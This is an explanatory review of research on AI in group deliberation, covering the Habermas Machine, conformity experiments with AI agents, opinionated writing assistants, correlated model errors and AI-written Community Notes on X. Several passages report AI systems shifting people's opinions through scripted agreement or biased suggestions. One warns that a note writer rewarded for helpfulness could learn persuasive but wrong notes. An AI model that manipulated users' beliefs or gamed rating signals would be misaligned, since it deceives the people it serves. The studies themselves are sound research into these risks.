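In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population used the machine for an hour a week over three weeks. They considered nine questions, and agreement rose about as much as it had in the earlier groups. Opinion on Brexit did not move, but on some other questions it moved in the same direction across groups. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

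Separate groups might converge because the same good arguments persuaded them, or because one model wrote all their statements. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between statements that favoured a position and later movement toward it (p = 0.15), which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest influence from the model.

Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one did not. Whether prison reduces crime is partly a factual question, and participants had to rely on what they already knew and what they read in the statements. According to *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), this is typical of experiments on tools that support deliberation, which use familiar topics such as immigration and the minimum wage and so begin after people have learned about the issue. The paper suggests that an AI could help people question and clarify what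 they have read in a shared briefing before they deliberate or vote.

### What agreement shows

On a factual question, a group can become more accurate while its agreement index falls. The town forum begins with 60 members who are wrong and 40 who are right, so its index is 20. If four more members adopt the wrong answer, the index rises by eight points to 28, which is about the average gain in the trials. If ten members instead learn the true figures, the forum splits evenly and the index falls to zero.

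Opinions in the trials moved toward the majority in 29 to 32% of rounds and toward the minority in 20 to 26%. If the same happened with factual questions, Condorcet's reasoning suggests that this shift would raise accuracy when members are usually right and lower it when they are usually wrong. A drafter that helps on easy questions could therefore mislead people on questions where misconceptions are common.

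Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned more about the issue, but the researchers did not test whether they had.

Even the opinion change is smaller than the endorsement figures suggest. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Perhaps many people just preferred the machine's wording. A later section considers how AI wording affects the variety of opinions.

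Later trials have used different tools, so they don't replicate these results, and they don't provide the missing evidence about knowledge. *Agora* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 44 students practised finding consensus with AI personas based on human voices. It reports improvements in the statements students wrote and in their self-rated ability to take other people's perspectives, neither of which measures factual knowledge. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, tests a format in which an AI drafts consensus statements and participants vote on them between rounds of an online deliberation. Its stated aims are deeper discussion and consensus.

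A short factual quiz before and after the sessions would fill that gap with little extra work. Giving half of the groups an expert briefing first would show whether the AI's drafts keep what people have just learned or leave it out.

### Does seeking endorsement replace reasoning?

The political theorist Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the machine leaves out the central part of deliberation. He argues that people deliberate to work out what their preferences should be, by giving reasons and answering those of others. The machine takes the preferences people already have and searches for the text that will attract the most support. Participants write opinions and judge statements alone, so they can't defend a view, question someone else's or discover through argument that they were wrong.

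Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine needs an agreed text to succeed, so a group can't finish by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He says Habermas argued that people in a discussion should be open to agreement, but did not make agreement the required result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts a similar point by another philosopher, Volpe. In April 2025, Habermas publicly distanced himself from the project and said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). Google DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use his name again.

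The researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* on BLOG@CACM, adds that the trials did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think its author is neutral. This concerns accuracy as well as democracy, because people may scrutinize a false claim less in a neutral-sounding summary than they would if it came from an open advocate.

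The machine's developers respond to objections of this kind in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the sake of a discussion, whether or not they personally believe them. A group statement can therefore record where members agree and where they disagree, which can set the agenda for further talks. The AI's texts are proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, and a vote or negotiation may follow. The developers accept that written, private exchanges lose some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but argue that privacy frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

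This is a good answer to the charge that the machine must force a consensus, but it is less convincing on whether participants exchange reasons. Critiques can contain reasons, and they clearly affected the revised statements, so some reasons do reach other participants. But they do so only in the machine's wording, and only if the resulting statement is predicted to win people's approval.

That filter could be a serious problem when an unpopular answer is right. Groups do well on the Wason card puzzle because a member who understands it can keep answering objections until the others understand it too. In the Habermas Machine, the second model would receive four wrong answers and one right one, and would probably predict that four members would rank the right one low. Even if the language model identified the solution, the voting rule would favour a different statement. Tessler and colleagues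 did not test such puzzles, so this is a prediction.

The problem could be worse in larger groups. The developers warn that seeking everyone's endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But if only five of the 1,000 know the police figures, at least 95 tables will have nobody who knows them, and the figures would reach the final text only if they were kept through three rounds of drafting.

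### Maps of opinion and sets of statements

Other tools keep people's statements separate instead of combining them into one text. On Polis, people post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups participants who vote alike and shows which statements unite or divide the groups. In the town forum, it might show that both camps want the council to publish injury figures but disagree about the limit itself. Asha's figures would stay visible because Polis, unlike the Habermas Machine, leaves people's sentences intact. However, people respond with votes rather than arguments, and the groups can agree on a popular falsehood as easily as on a truth.

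Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to the number of people who hold them. If the forum asked for five statements, every 20 like-minded members would be entitled to one, so the 60 who say "no" would get about three and the 40 who say "yes" about two. The minority, which is right, would keep its own statements, but readers would not be told that these are the correct ones.

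A successor, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), shows how a language model writes these statements. The software identifies a group of people with similar views, gives the model their descriptions, and asks for "a short, strong opinion" with a single clear stance. The instructions forbid summary-style language and lists of viewpoints. A statement written this way is nearly the opposite of a compromise text, and any factual claims in it should be easier to spot and check.

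These guarantees of fair representation depend on the model producing the statement that best meets a given goal. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out that generative social choice simply assumes this happens. The paper instead treats writing as a series of small choices, one word or word fragment at a time, and builds fairness into those choices. When a group needs a single statement, the method aims to make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. Suppose that three members would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, but this rule chooses the second. The rule would give a lone member some protection, whether that member knows the facts or is badly mistaken.

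Tools can also rank statements by bridging, which means approval from people who usually disagree (X's Community Notes uses a related rule). Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground*, worked with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The researchers first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel, and used bridging to find common ground within each. They then held a joint dialogue. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the resulting statements, which included demands to world leaders.

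That is a remarkable level of agreement on such a subject, though peacebuilders are presumably more willing to agree than other citizens. It shows which demands both sides could support, but it does not show whether meeting them would bring peace.

*Habermolt* (2026) takes people further out of the process by giving them AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. It does this because AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion evolves. Using representatives could save time, but a user who never reads what they have said can't learn from them.

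### Reporting disagreement as a result

Some recent systems report unresolved disputes as findings. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for policymakers in which all the debaters are AI personas. The system first chooses which affected groups to represent and gives each persona a set of values. The personas then propose policies and object to one another's arguments. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the system counts unanswered objections as conceded. A proposal survives only if the remaining arguments against it have been reconciled. The system then reports the reasons behind each position and assesses the proposals by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the personas don't converge, the report explains why.

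For the speed limit, such a report could set out the cases of a cyclist, a bus driver and a shopkeeper side by side. But an objection isn't true just because no persona answers it, and a model might invent a statistic that no persona challenges. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models, that experts need to interpret the reasoning and that nobody should treat the output as a consultation with the public. The system can rerun a past policy debate using only web pages from before it ended, and can alter the scenario to check that the AI isn't just remembering what happened. These reruns test how well the system reproduces political outcomes, but they don't test whether people become better informed by reading its reports.

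*EJAI* (2026), a tool for local disputes over data centres, ties disagreement more closely to evidence. It gives two AI personas the same evidence, lets the second respond to the first and summarises the exchange in a table. The paper's benchmark includes scores for how distinct the positions remain and how well the rebuttals are grounded in evidence.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that language models discussing an issue can reach consensus after losing facts and viewpoints needed to understand it. A forum that lets AIs deliberate before people see the result should therefore publish the original evidence alongside the conclusion.

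The right response to a disagreement also depends on its cause. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that when AI agents disagree because they haven't yet settled how to understand a case, the system should usually gather more context before asking a person to review it. A forum could do the same with its human members. If they disagree about whether injuries fell, the drafter should ask for the police records and leave the question open until someone produces them. If they agree on the injuries and journey times but still disagree about the limit, the drafter can state both positions and let them vote.

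## Evidence on whether AI participants make opinions more alike

A drafting tool like the Habermas Machine is meant to help people find common ground, but other AI participants could make members more alike unintentionally. This could happen in three ways, each of which needs its own measure. Members might adopt an AI's opinion, as when 30 of them switch to "no" after reading its post. They might adopt its wording or framing, and start calling the speed limit "a proportionate measure". Several AIs might also share an error, such as an injury count from the same mistaken news report, and pass it on to everyone.

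| What becomes more alike | How researchers measure it | What the measure can't show |
|---|---|---|
| People's opinions | Ratings before and after contact with the AI, ideally compared with a control group | Whether the AI's opinion was right |
| People's wording | How much of the AI's text people keep, or how similar their texts are according to text-comparison software | Whether people believe what they wrote |
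| AIs' errors | How often two models choose the same wrong answer or accept the same false claim | Whether people would follow them |

### Conformity to several AIs

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people answered an easy visual question after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in an average of 37% of trials. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) looked for a similar effect with AIs. Each of 127 British and American participants discussed a factual statement and a question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50, and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds.

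For some participants, all three agents argued against them throughout. For others, one agent argued against them and two supported them. In a third version, the two supporters switched to the opponent's side, one in round three and the other in round four.

On factual statements, participants' opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them, and least when only one did. Midway through, confidence had risen 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations more with three opposing agents than with one. When the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than with one opposing agent. Opinions on questions of values moved less, and did so less consistently.

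Lee and Lee report no measure of accuracy. The slower change with a lone opponent is hard to interpret because those participants heard fewer opposing arguments and had two agents supporting them. The agents opposed whatever each person believed, so they pushed people who disagreed with one another in opposite directions. The experiment therefore shows that participants conformed to AI majorities, but not that opinions across a population became more alike. For that, the AIs would have to push everyone toward the same view, as several accounts running on one model might. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected coordinated pressure and became surer of their original view.

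An AI can also influence people by appearing to change its mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that promoted healthy eating. In some chats, a second AI called "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'" raised doubts, then agreed with the first AI in the third of five turns. People's attitudes changed more when Yuu was persuaded than when they talked with the first AI alone, and less when Yuu remained unpersuaded. The advice was sound, but Yuu's agreement was scripted and so was no evidence for it. An operator could use the same method to promote a falsehood.

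Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured accuracy. Their 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a person in an old US census earned more than $50,000, then read advice from AIs one after another and answered again. Each AI's advice came from a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases, and GPT-4o wrote the accompanying explanation.

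People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced this overreliance, while wide disagreement confused people.

Agreement among independent advisers is strong evidence, so following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. But these advisers had learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence, and people would have struggled to judge how much weaker from the advice alone.

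### The share of AI agents in a group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied how many members of each 24-member group were AIs. Members met a new partner in each of 40 rounds. Both wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure, then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determined the humans' pay. The human participants, recruited at Chinese universities, knew that a partner might be an AI, but AI partners were not labelled.

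| Share of AIs | Humans in the group | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

To see whether the humans or the AIs had adapted more, the researchers measured how much closer each member's descriptions moved, from first to last, to the other side's average starting point. In the group with three AIs, the AIs moved 0.82 toward the humans and the humans moved 0.58 toward the AIs, a difference that could be due to chance. In the groups where at least a third of members were AIs, the humans moved significantly further than the AIs.

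The words the group settled on also changed, from ones like "rabbit" and "sit" with three AIs to "triangle" and "square" with 18. The six humans in the 18-AI group agreed less with the final description than people in the three-AI group did.

Chen and colleagues report that when a third of members were AIs, the AIs contributed 60.7% of the final words. This figure overstates the AIs' influence because it is corrected for group size, so 50% would mean that they had influence in proportion to their numbers. Without the correction, they would account for roughly 44% of the early uses of those words.

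Judging by the numbers of participants, each row of the table also describes a single group. The dip in the middle could be partly due to an unusual group, although two other groups that were one-third AI, with different instructions, did no better. A third such group, in which the AIs ran on a smaller model, reached 0.725. With so few groups, forum operators have little basis for treating the percentages as thresholds.

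The task had no right answer, and the game paid people to match their partners, so moving toward a large, steady majority was sensible. The result is much better evidence about how conventions of wording spread than about beliefs.

Weak evidence suggests that labels might slow the spread of AI wording. Afterwards, participants looked at some of their partners' descriptions, guessed who had written them and rated how willing they would be to adopt them. Ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale when participants guessed that the author was an AI. But people may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description, and the pattern reversed among the six people in the group with the most AIs.

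### Writing with an opinionated AI

Members who write their posts with an AI assistant may take on its views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

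Co-author Mor Naaman and his team have since run two more experiments, with over 2,500 people in total, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one participant typed "In my view", the AI assistant suggested completing the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

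People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale of 1 to 5, than people who wrote without it. The difference also appeared among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did little to protect them. These results don't show whether people's beliefs became more or less accurate. The suggestions contained reasons, so some people may have met an argument they hadn't considered, but the suggestion about the Constitution presents a contested legal claim as settled.

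Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions to give a plausible account of how AI could make opinions more alike. Reading and judging AI suggestions takes up much of the effort that writers would otherwise put into forming ideas. Writers still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

People may not edit much when an AI writes out their opinions for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on three political propositions each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them based on their rating from 0 to 100, their bullet points or a paragraph of their own. The researchers asked participants to edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. The figure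 stayed below 30% even when the AI had only the rating and had to make up all the reasons.

People therefore did not correct reasons wrongly attributed to them. They may not have come to believe these reasons, and some were perhaps just in a hurry. But other members of a forum couldn't tell that the reasons weren't the poster's own. If one model gave 20 people the same point about journey times, their posts could look like 20 independent judgments. Labelling the forum's AI participants wouldn't help, because these posts would come from human accounts.

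### How similar models' outputs are

The risk is greater if different companies' models write alike, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports they do. The paper compared many models' answers to the same open-ended prompts, using software to score how similar they were. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which the paper describes as falling into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

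Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside dozens of rarer comparisons, so only one idea dominated. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

Their more serious objection is to the baseline. The original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two answers to one question will share a topic and some vocabulary. Among pairs of same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still passed the original paper's threshold for high similarity. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown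 whether people would have been more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt, which a forum operator can do, reliably made answers more varied.

Models agree on some contested issues and differ on others. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models about 107 such issues. On 21 issues, every model that answered the full set took one side at least 95% of the time, while on others, such as school uniforms, they varied a lot. All of them always agreed that AI benefits society, which would be a problem in a forum on whether the council should use AI. Giving the models arguments to read often changed their stance, so an operator who wants varied AI participants could give them different source material instead of relying on different brands.

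For factual questions, shared errors matter more than shared style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, to avoid counting shared knowledge as shared error. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies. However, random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers would seem plausible to anyone, including people.

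Models often make the same mistakes, which limits what an operator can gain by polling many of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The weaker models in the pool presumably also made the vote less accurate. Sometimes no model has the answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

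Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that mixing models from different companies, a common remedy for shared errors, helped little. They used simple programs to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of program, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of program, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. The number of shared errors depends on how often each model is wrong as well as how much their errors overlap, so an operator might gain more by choosing a more accurate model than by choosing one from another company.

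The same paper describes a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. An operator would ask two models separately whether injuries fell and whether injuries did not fall. If both models answer "yes" to both questions, they share an error, whatever the police records show. But the check can't catch two models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

### When AIs discuss with one another

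Shao shows that having AIs rehearse a discussion could mislead an operator about where the members will end up. In his replay of 100 human groups, each AI started from one participant's initial answer to the Wason puzzle. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85% of the AI groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

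The AIs could have agreed because they influenced one another or because copies of one model solve a puzzle the same way. To distinguish between these explanations, Shao hid each AI's messages from the other AIs.

| Mode | Could the AIs read one another's messages? | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | No | 26% | 5% |
| Chat | Yes | 55% | 32% |
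| Reasoning | No | 91% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Yes | 88% | 12% |

In chat mode, discussion produced nearly as much new agreement on wrong answers as on the right one. In reasoning mode, the AIs mostly agreed without any discussion, so conformity explains little of their consensus. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

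Models went along with a majority in other tests too. All six models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) moved toward a made-up consensus answer, though almost never when it differed greatly in meaning from their own. In Carro and colleagues' single-model judging panels, correct minorities often gave in to the majority.

Discussion between different models may do better. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AIs forecast 202 real events, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then revise their own. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one of these models. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, a penalty that rises steeply the lower the probability given to what actually happened.

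| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models | Split among them | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model | Split among them | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row is significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. The gain was also small, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a typical probability of 62% instead of 61%. Still, a rough comparison of the two kinds of group, based on the published figures, gives p of about 0.01 when all the models had the same information, but no clear difference when the information was split.

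### Is agreement on a true answer a problem?

On factual questions, people's beliefs ought to converge on the truth. It isn't a problem if the whole forum learns the injury count, or if debunking leaves fewer people believing false theories.

The reply works only if the pull toward agreement is stronger when the AI is right. It was in Liu and colleagues' quiz, but the chat-mode AIs in Shao's replay favoured the truth much less strongly. An operator therefore can't assume that convergence is a good sign without checking some of the answers. The reply also doesn't cover questions of value, where a gain in accuracy can't offset the loss of a minority's reasons.

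However, AI participants don't always reduce variety. ArgumentBot widened the range of arguments when it acted as a moderator, and the AI conversations that Kroner Dale and colleagues studied did not narrow the spread of opinion. The effect depends largely on whether the AI argues for one answer or raises points the group has left out.

### Telling learning from conformity

People move toward an AI's answer both when they learn from it and when they merely conform to it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an answer they knew came from an AI. They changed 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed with them and almost none when it agreed. This figure alone doesn't show whether they had noticed something new in the faces or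 just deferred.

To learn whether people are telling an AI's good arguments from its bad ones or merely conforming, researchers must randomly assign the side the AI takes on questions with a known answer. If people merely conform, the AI should win over the same share of those who disagree with it whether it is right or wrong, but if they are judging its arguments well, it should win over a larger share when it is right.

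Other changes to an experiment would help to explain why people move.

| Change to the experiment | If people respond to the arguments | If people respond to the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Post the same arguments from one AI account or split them among three | About as many switch | More switch with three accounts |
| Show the AIs' answers without their reasons | Few switch | Almost as many switch |
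| Ask a new question that the same argument would answer | Accuracy improves | Accuracy stays the same |

Researchers should also ask people again later, in private and without the AI, to learn whether those people adopted its errors or only went along with them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment of this kind, in which people classified simulated medical images with advice from a biased AI and then did the same task alone.

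To measure whether AI participants make opinions more alike, researchers would need to compare many groups that include AI with many that discuss the same question without it. Members of a group influence one another, so 24 people in one chat provide only one observation of how a group converges. Recording each member's reasons as well as their answer would show whether members who now agree on the injury count have also stopped mentioning journey times.

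## Observation of labelled AI on live platforms

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people recruited for studies. On the social network X, people come across labelled AI systems as they read and argue. Some of these systems write Community Notes, the short, sourced comments that X displays under misleading posts. Another, the chatbot Grok, answers anyone who tags it in a thread. Observing X lets researchers see how people treat an AI's contributions when no researcher has asked them to pay attention, but researchers can seldom tell whether anyone's beliefs become more accurate.

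### How Community Notes chooses what to display

Volunteers called contributors propose notes, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X displayed the notes with the highest average rating, the larger political camp could decide what everyone saw. X uses bridging instead, so a note needs approval from both sides. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the algorithm:

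predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean is how generous raters are in general, and the rater term is how much more or less generous one person is. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so their product raises the predicted rating when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without self-reported political views. The note term captures approval that the algorithm can't attribute to generosity or a shared viewpoint, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score. X displays a note if its score passes a threshold.

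Suppose someone posts on X that the town's speed limit did not reduce injuries, and 100 people rate two notes on the post. Ninety support the limit (viewpoint +1) and ten oppose it (−1). The overall mean is 0.4 and every rater term is zero.

| Note | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Rating from supporters | Rating from opponents | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Police records list 62 injuries in the two years before the limit and 48 in the two years after." | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.4 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.4 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
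| "The limit works, and only selfish drivers deny it." | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.00 | 0.90 |

The insult has a slightly higher average because supporters outnumber opponents nine to one. But the police figures have a score more than four times as high because both groups found them helpful.

The formula includes no measure of whether a note is true. If the first note had swapped the two figures and nobody had opened the source, both camps might have rated it just as highly.

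### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new AI writer must first pass automated checks on its 50 latest notes, including whether their links work and whether they stick to the claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on how people rate its notes, up to a maximum of 500. The rating form labels AI-written notes in purple text. Only humans can rate notes.

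In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe one of these writers, which they built at MIT and ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system used a version of Grok to search the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It turned down 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 7% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, although only about half of the posts received both AI and human notes. In total, 42,521 people gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

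Raters in the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more, an advantage of ten points on a scale of 0 to 100. The advantage varied with the rater's viewpoint *v*, which is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for people who rate like the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

The formula still gives the AI notes a ten-point advantage for a rater at −0.5, but only one point at +0.5, and beyond about +0.55 it predicts that raters prefer the human notes. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was 9.8 points among neutral raters, 9.5 on the left and 1.2 on the right. The difference on the right is small enough that chance could explain it, although they describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum.

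The AI advantage is smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Some of the ten-point advantage therefore probably comes from differences in which posts received each kind of note and who rated the notes.

### Why X displayed fewer of the AI notes

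Raters liked the AI notes at least as much as the human ones, but X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. A likely reason is that the AI notes often came later. Human contributors could write about any post as soon as they saw it, whereas X passed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note received 51 ratings, while the median AI note received 22.

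The algorithm pulls every note's score toward zero, but less strongly when the note has more ratings. Suppose a note with *n* ratings keeps *n*/(*n* + 10) of the score it would otherwise have. A note that would otherwise score 0.45 would then score 0.38 with 51 ratings but only 0.31 with 22. If the threshold were 0.35, X would display the note only in the first case, even though raters liked it equally well in both.

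To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a significant difference. With so few ratings left, only 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have passed the threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Timing may well explain why X displayed fewer AI notes, but the data don't establish that X would have displayed more AI notes than human notes if both had started at the same time.

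The AI's notes had problems besides lateness. Among people who gave a note less than full marks, 37% said the AI's note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. This often happened when the AI took a joke or a personal opinion literally and corrected it.

### Helpful notes and accurate notes

Li and Bakker's closest measure of accuracy is a tag that dissatisfied raters could use to mark a note as incorrect, though they had no answer key to check against. They used the tag in 24.0% of their ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of their ratings of human notes, with no detectable difference between the two. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes. The AI notes did cite Reuters and the BBC more often, while human notes relied more on other posts on X, but a note can cite a good source and still misreport it.

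The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and videos. This could mean that the AI was better informed where authoritative sources exist, or only that raters found its notes on those topics easier to approve of. The study also can't show whether the label raised or lowered the notes' ratings, because every AI note carried one.

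Before X admitted AI writers to Community Notes, Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on the program, warned that a system rewarded for helpfulness might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. They suggested having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it while a human rater decides, much like the debates that improved people's judgments in earlier experiments.

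X's own Community Writer, the largest AI writer, now depends heavily on ratings. It uses two models from the Grok family, one of them trained on what people had previously found helpful, and each drafts up to three notes per post. Other programs discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Another program checks the ratings of each public note every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers time, but the program would also delete a correct note that the first few raters disliked.

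Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Those notes predate the AI writers. To repeat the check today, specialists would verify every claim in a random sample of displayed notes with the labels removed. X could test whether notes improve readers' beliefs by hiding some notes from a random share of readers and asking both groups the same factual question.

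### How much of Community Notes AI now writes

The AI share of notes has grown quickly. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, AI writers produced about 11% of displayed notes in December 2025 and 18% in early January 2026. Miller and colleagues report that by June the Community Writer alone was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both had a surviving note on a post, the Community Writer's came earlier 60% of the time.

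Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, argue that AI adds to what human writers do. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. They take the first figure to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But human writers may never have noticed some of those posts, and some writers may have stopped trying because an AI usually proposes a note first.

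Their other figures suggest that AI notes replaced some human notes. The number of displayed notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, everyone else combined was producing about 11% fewer than a year earlier (1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89). The number from humans must have fallen further, because "everyone else" includes other AI writers. This doesn't show that AI drove people away, since Indicator says participation was already gently declining.

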